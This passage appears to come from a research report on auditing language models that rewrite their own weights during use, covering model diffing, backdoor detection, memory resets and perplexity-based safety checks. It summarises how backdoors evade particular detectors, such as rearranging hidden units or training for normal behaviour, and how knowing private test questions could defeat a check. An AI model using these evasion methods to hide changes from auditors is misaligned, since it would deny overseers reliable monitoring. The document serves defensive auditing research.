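An auditor can easily calculate how far a fast memory has moved from its initial state, but the memory is supposed to change. The auditor would therefore first have to run the network on many ordinary texts to find the normal range. These runs take relatively little compute because they need no outer training.

The distance can overstate or understate how much the model's behavior has changed. Swapping two hidden units in one of HOPE's two-layer memories, along with their connections, moves many weights without changing any output. But a tiny change to the weights can reverse a decision if the model was close to the boundary between refusing and complying.

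The direction of a weight change may be more informative than its size. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) subtracted a model's original weights from its fine-tuned weights and found that the main directions of the difference corresponded to newly acquired behaviors. In models trained to forget certain topics, the method detected requests about those topics with up to 95 percent accuracy.

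A similar analysis of DeltaNet would be simplest early in a text. Each delta-rule write changes the memory along one direction, so ten tokens can change it along at most ten. In a 64-by-64 memory, 64 tokens are enough to affect every direction, and individual tokens' contributions become harder to separate.

### Comparing model versions

Researchers have made more progress in comparing ordinary models before and after fine-tuning, a method called model diffing. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) suggests that model diffing could have flagged the excessive flattery in a GPT-4o update before OpenAI released it.

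*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder et al., 2025) compared the activations of original and fine-tuned models on the first few words of unrelated text. The differences often revealed the subject of the fine-tuning. An AI agent given this information was more than twice as good as agents that could only chat with the models at identifying the general purpose of the training. But mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly removed the trace, so a network that updates itself on varied documents may leave a much weaker trace.

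Other studies looked for backdoors, hidden behaviors that appear when the input contains a secret trigger. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) gave a language model a one-page summary of the weight changes in a small code-writing model and a short description of what the fine-tuning was meant to do.

| Type of fine-tuned model | Flagged from weights | Flagged from outputs |
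|---|---|---|
| Backdoor, all layers trained | 40 of 47 | 46 of 47 |
| Backdoor, small added matrices trained | 0 of 48 | 41 of 48 |

The reviewer also flagged 7 of 320 clean models from their weights. The simpler test of behavior, which used the outputs of the original and fine-tuned models on six example tasks, did at least as well. The failure on small added matrices matters for the sleep framework because its new experts have a similar form. But Bulut designed the summary for models with all layers trained, and a different summary might work better.

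The description of the intended change was essential. When it allowed the backdoor's behavior, the reviewer flagged only 1 of the 47 models. A self-modifying network has no such description for each update, so an auditor would have to write a general one, for example that reading documents may add facts but must not change which requests the model refuses.

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compares weight-, activation- and output-based methods on the same backdoored versions of a 4-billion-parameter model. The best method used weights and listed a word that identified the backdoor among its first ten results in 11 of 12 settings. This score overstates how easy detection would be, because the researchers knew which word to look for.

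They also found that hiding a backdoor from one method could leave it visible to another. Training a model to behave normally on ordinary inputs defeated the comparisons of activations and outputs but had little effect on the weight-based methods. Rearranging hidden units defeated the weight-based methods but had little effect on the comparisons. No single method withstood both, so an auditor would need at least two.

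All these studies used models that had finished fine-tuning, and none tested whether the methods transfer to fast weights. The methods may transfer, and an auditor of fast weights would have the advantage of knowing the exact starting point.

### Freezing or resetting one level

Larson's experiments show how resetting a memory can reveal where a model stores what it has just read. The model read 32 new pairs of words and then, given one word, recalled its partner with 99.95 percent accuracy on average. When Larson set the first memory to zero before the question, accuracy fell to between 0.02 and 3.4 percent in three training runs, compared with 3.1 percent for guessing. Accuracy stayed above 99 percent when the second memory was set to zero instead.

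Reading the first memory directly was much harder. Larson fitted linear formulas to recover the stored values from the memories' responses. The results averaged between 0.12 and 0.17 on a scale where 1 means a perfect match in direction, while the same method scored 0.89 on the activations just before the model's final output. More complex formulas might do better on the memories, but the result suggests an auditor may have to run the whole network to find out what a saved memory contains.

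An auditor resetting the 2022 matrix should restore its learned initial state rather than set it to zero, because the matrix can't change once all its entries are zero.

Freezing a level shows whether a behavior needs that level's further updates. In a related test on a reimplementation of HOPE's predecessor, *Titans Revisited* (2025) found that updating the memory alone, with the rest of the model frozen, wasn't enough for meaningful learning during use. A behavior may therefore depend on several levels working together. With five levels, freezing each one separately takes five extra runs, while testing every combination takes 32 runs in total.

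### Safety tests after use

Repeating the same safety questions after a long period of use is the most direct check on behavior. A self-modifying network updates its weights as it reads the questions, so earlier questions could affect later answers. An auditor should therefore test a copy and restore the saved state before each question.

*Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails* reports a check that doesn't require generating full answers. The provider keeps a private set of 100 harmful questions, each paired with the beginning of a harmful answer, and measures the model's perplexity on those beginnings before and after an update. Lower perplexity means the model assigns the text a higher probability. The score is the average drop in perplexity divided by the standard deviation of the drops. For example, an average drop of 8 with a standard deviation of 10 gives a score of 0.8, which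 would trigger a warning for the Llama-3 model (threshold 0.56) but not for the smallest Qwen model (threshold 0.91).

On four models, the check caught every harmful update in the final test and wrongly flagged at most 2 percent of harmless ones. It requires running the private questions, and 100 ordinary ones for comparison, through both versions of the model. The researchers warn that an attacker who learned or guessed the private questions could probably evade it. They also applied only five update steps before restoring the original weights, so the result doesn't show whether the check would catch gradual drift.

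In tests that generate answers, a model updated too many times on one request may begin as if it will comply and then produce nonsense. In one test, an automated judge classified all 50 such responses as harmful. Without a separate check for meaningless answers, an auditor could mistake a broken model for a dangerous one.

Testing a limited set of requests can also miss rare failures. If a model gives a harmful answer to 1 percent of the requests it might receive, an auditor who tests 100 of them at random has about a 37 percent chance of seeing no harmful answers.

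### Harmful inputs that change memories

Ordinary safety questions are least likely to reveal changes that depend on a trigger. *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (2026) reports that harmful inputs can create backdoor-like behavior in a clean model that adapts its weights during use.

Agents that store their memories outside the model's weights have a similar weakness. *MemForm* (2026) tests such agents with misleading experiences, feedback and tool outputs, and with changes to which events the agent retains and in what order. It compares how an agent responds to a later question when its memory was formed normally with how it responds when the memory was manipulated.

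An auditor could make the same comparison for fast weights by replaying a log with and without the suspicious input. The auditor would have to keep the remaining inputs in the same order, because each delta-rule write depends on what the memory already contains. If the difference appears only after a trigger, the auditor would still miss it unless the test questions included that trigger. Restoring the state saved before the harmful input would remove its effect even if the auditor never found the trigger, but the model would have to process all the later text again to recover what it had learned since.
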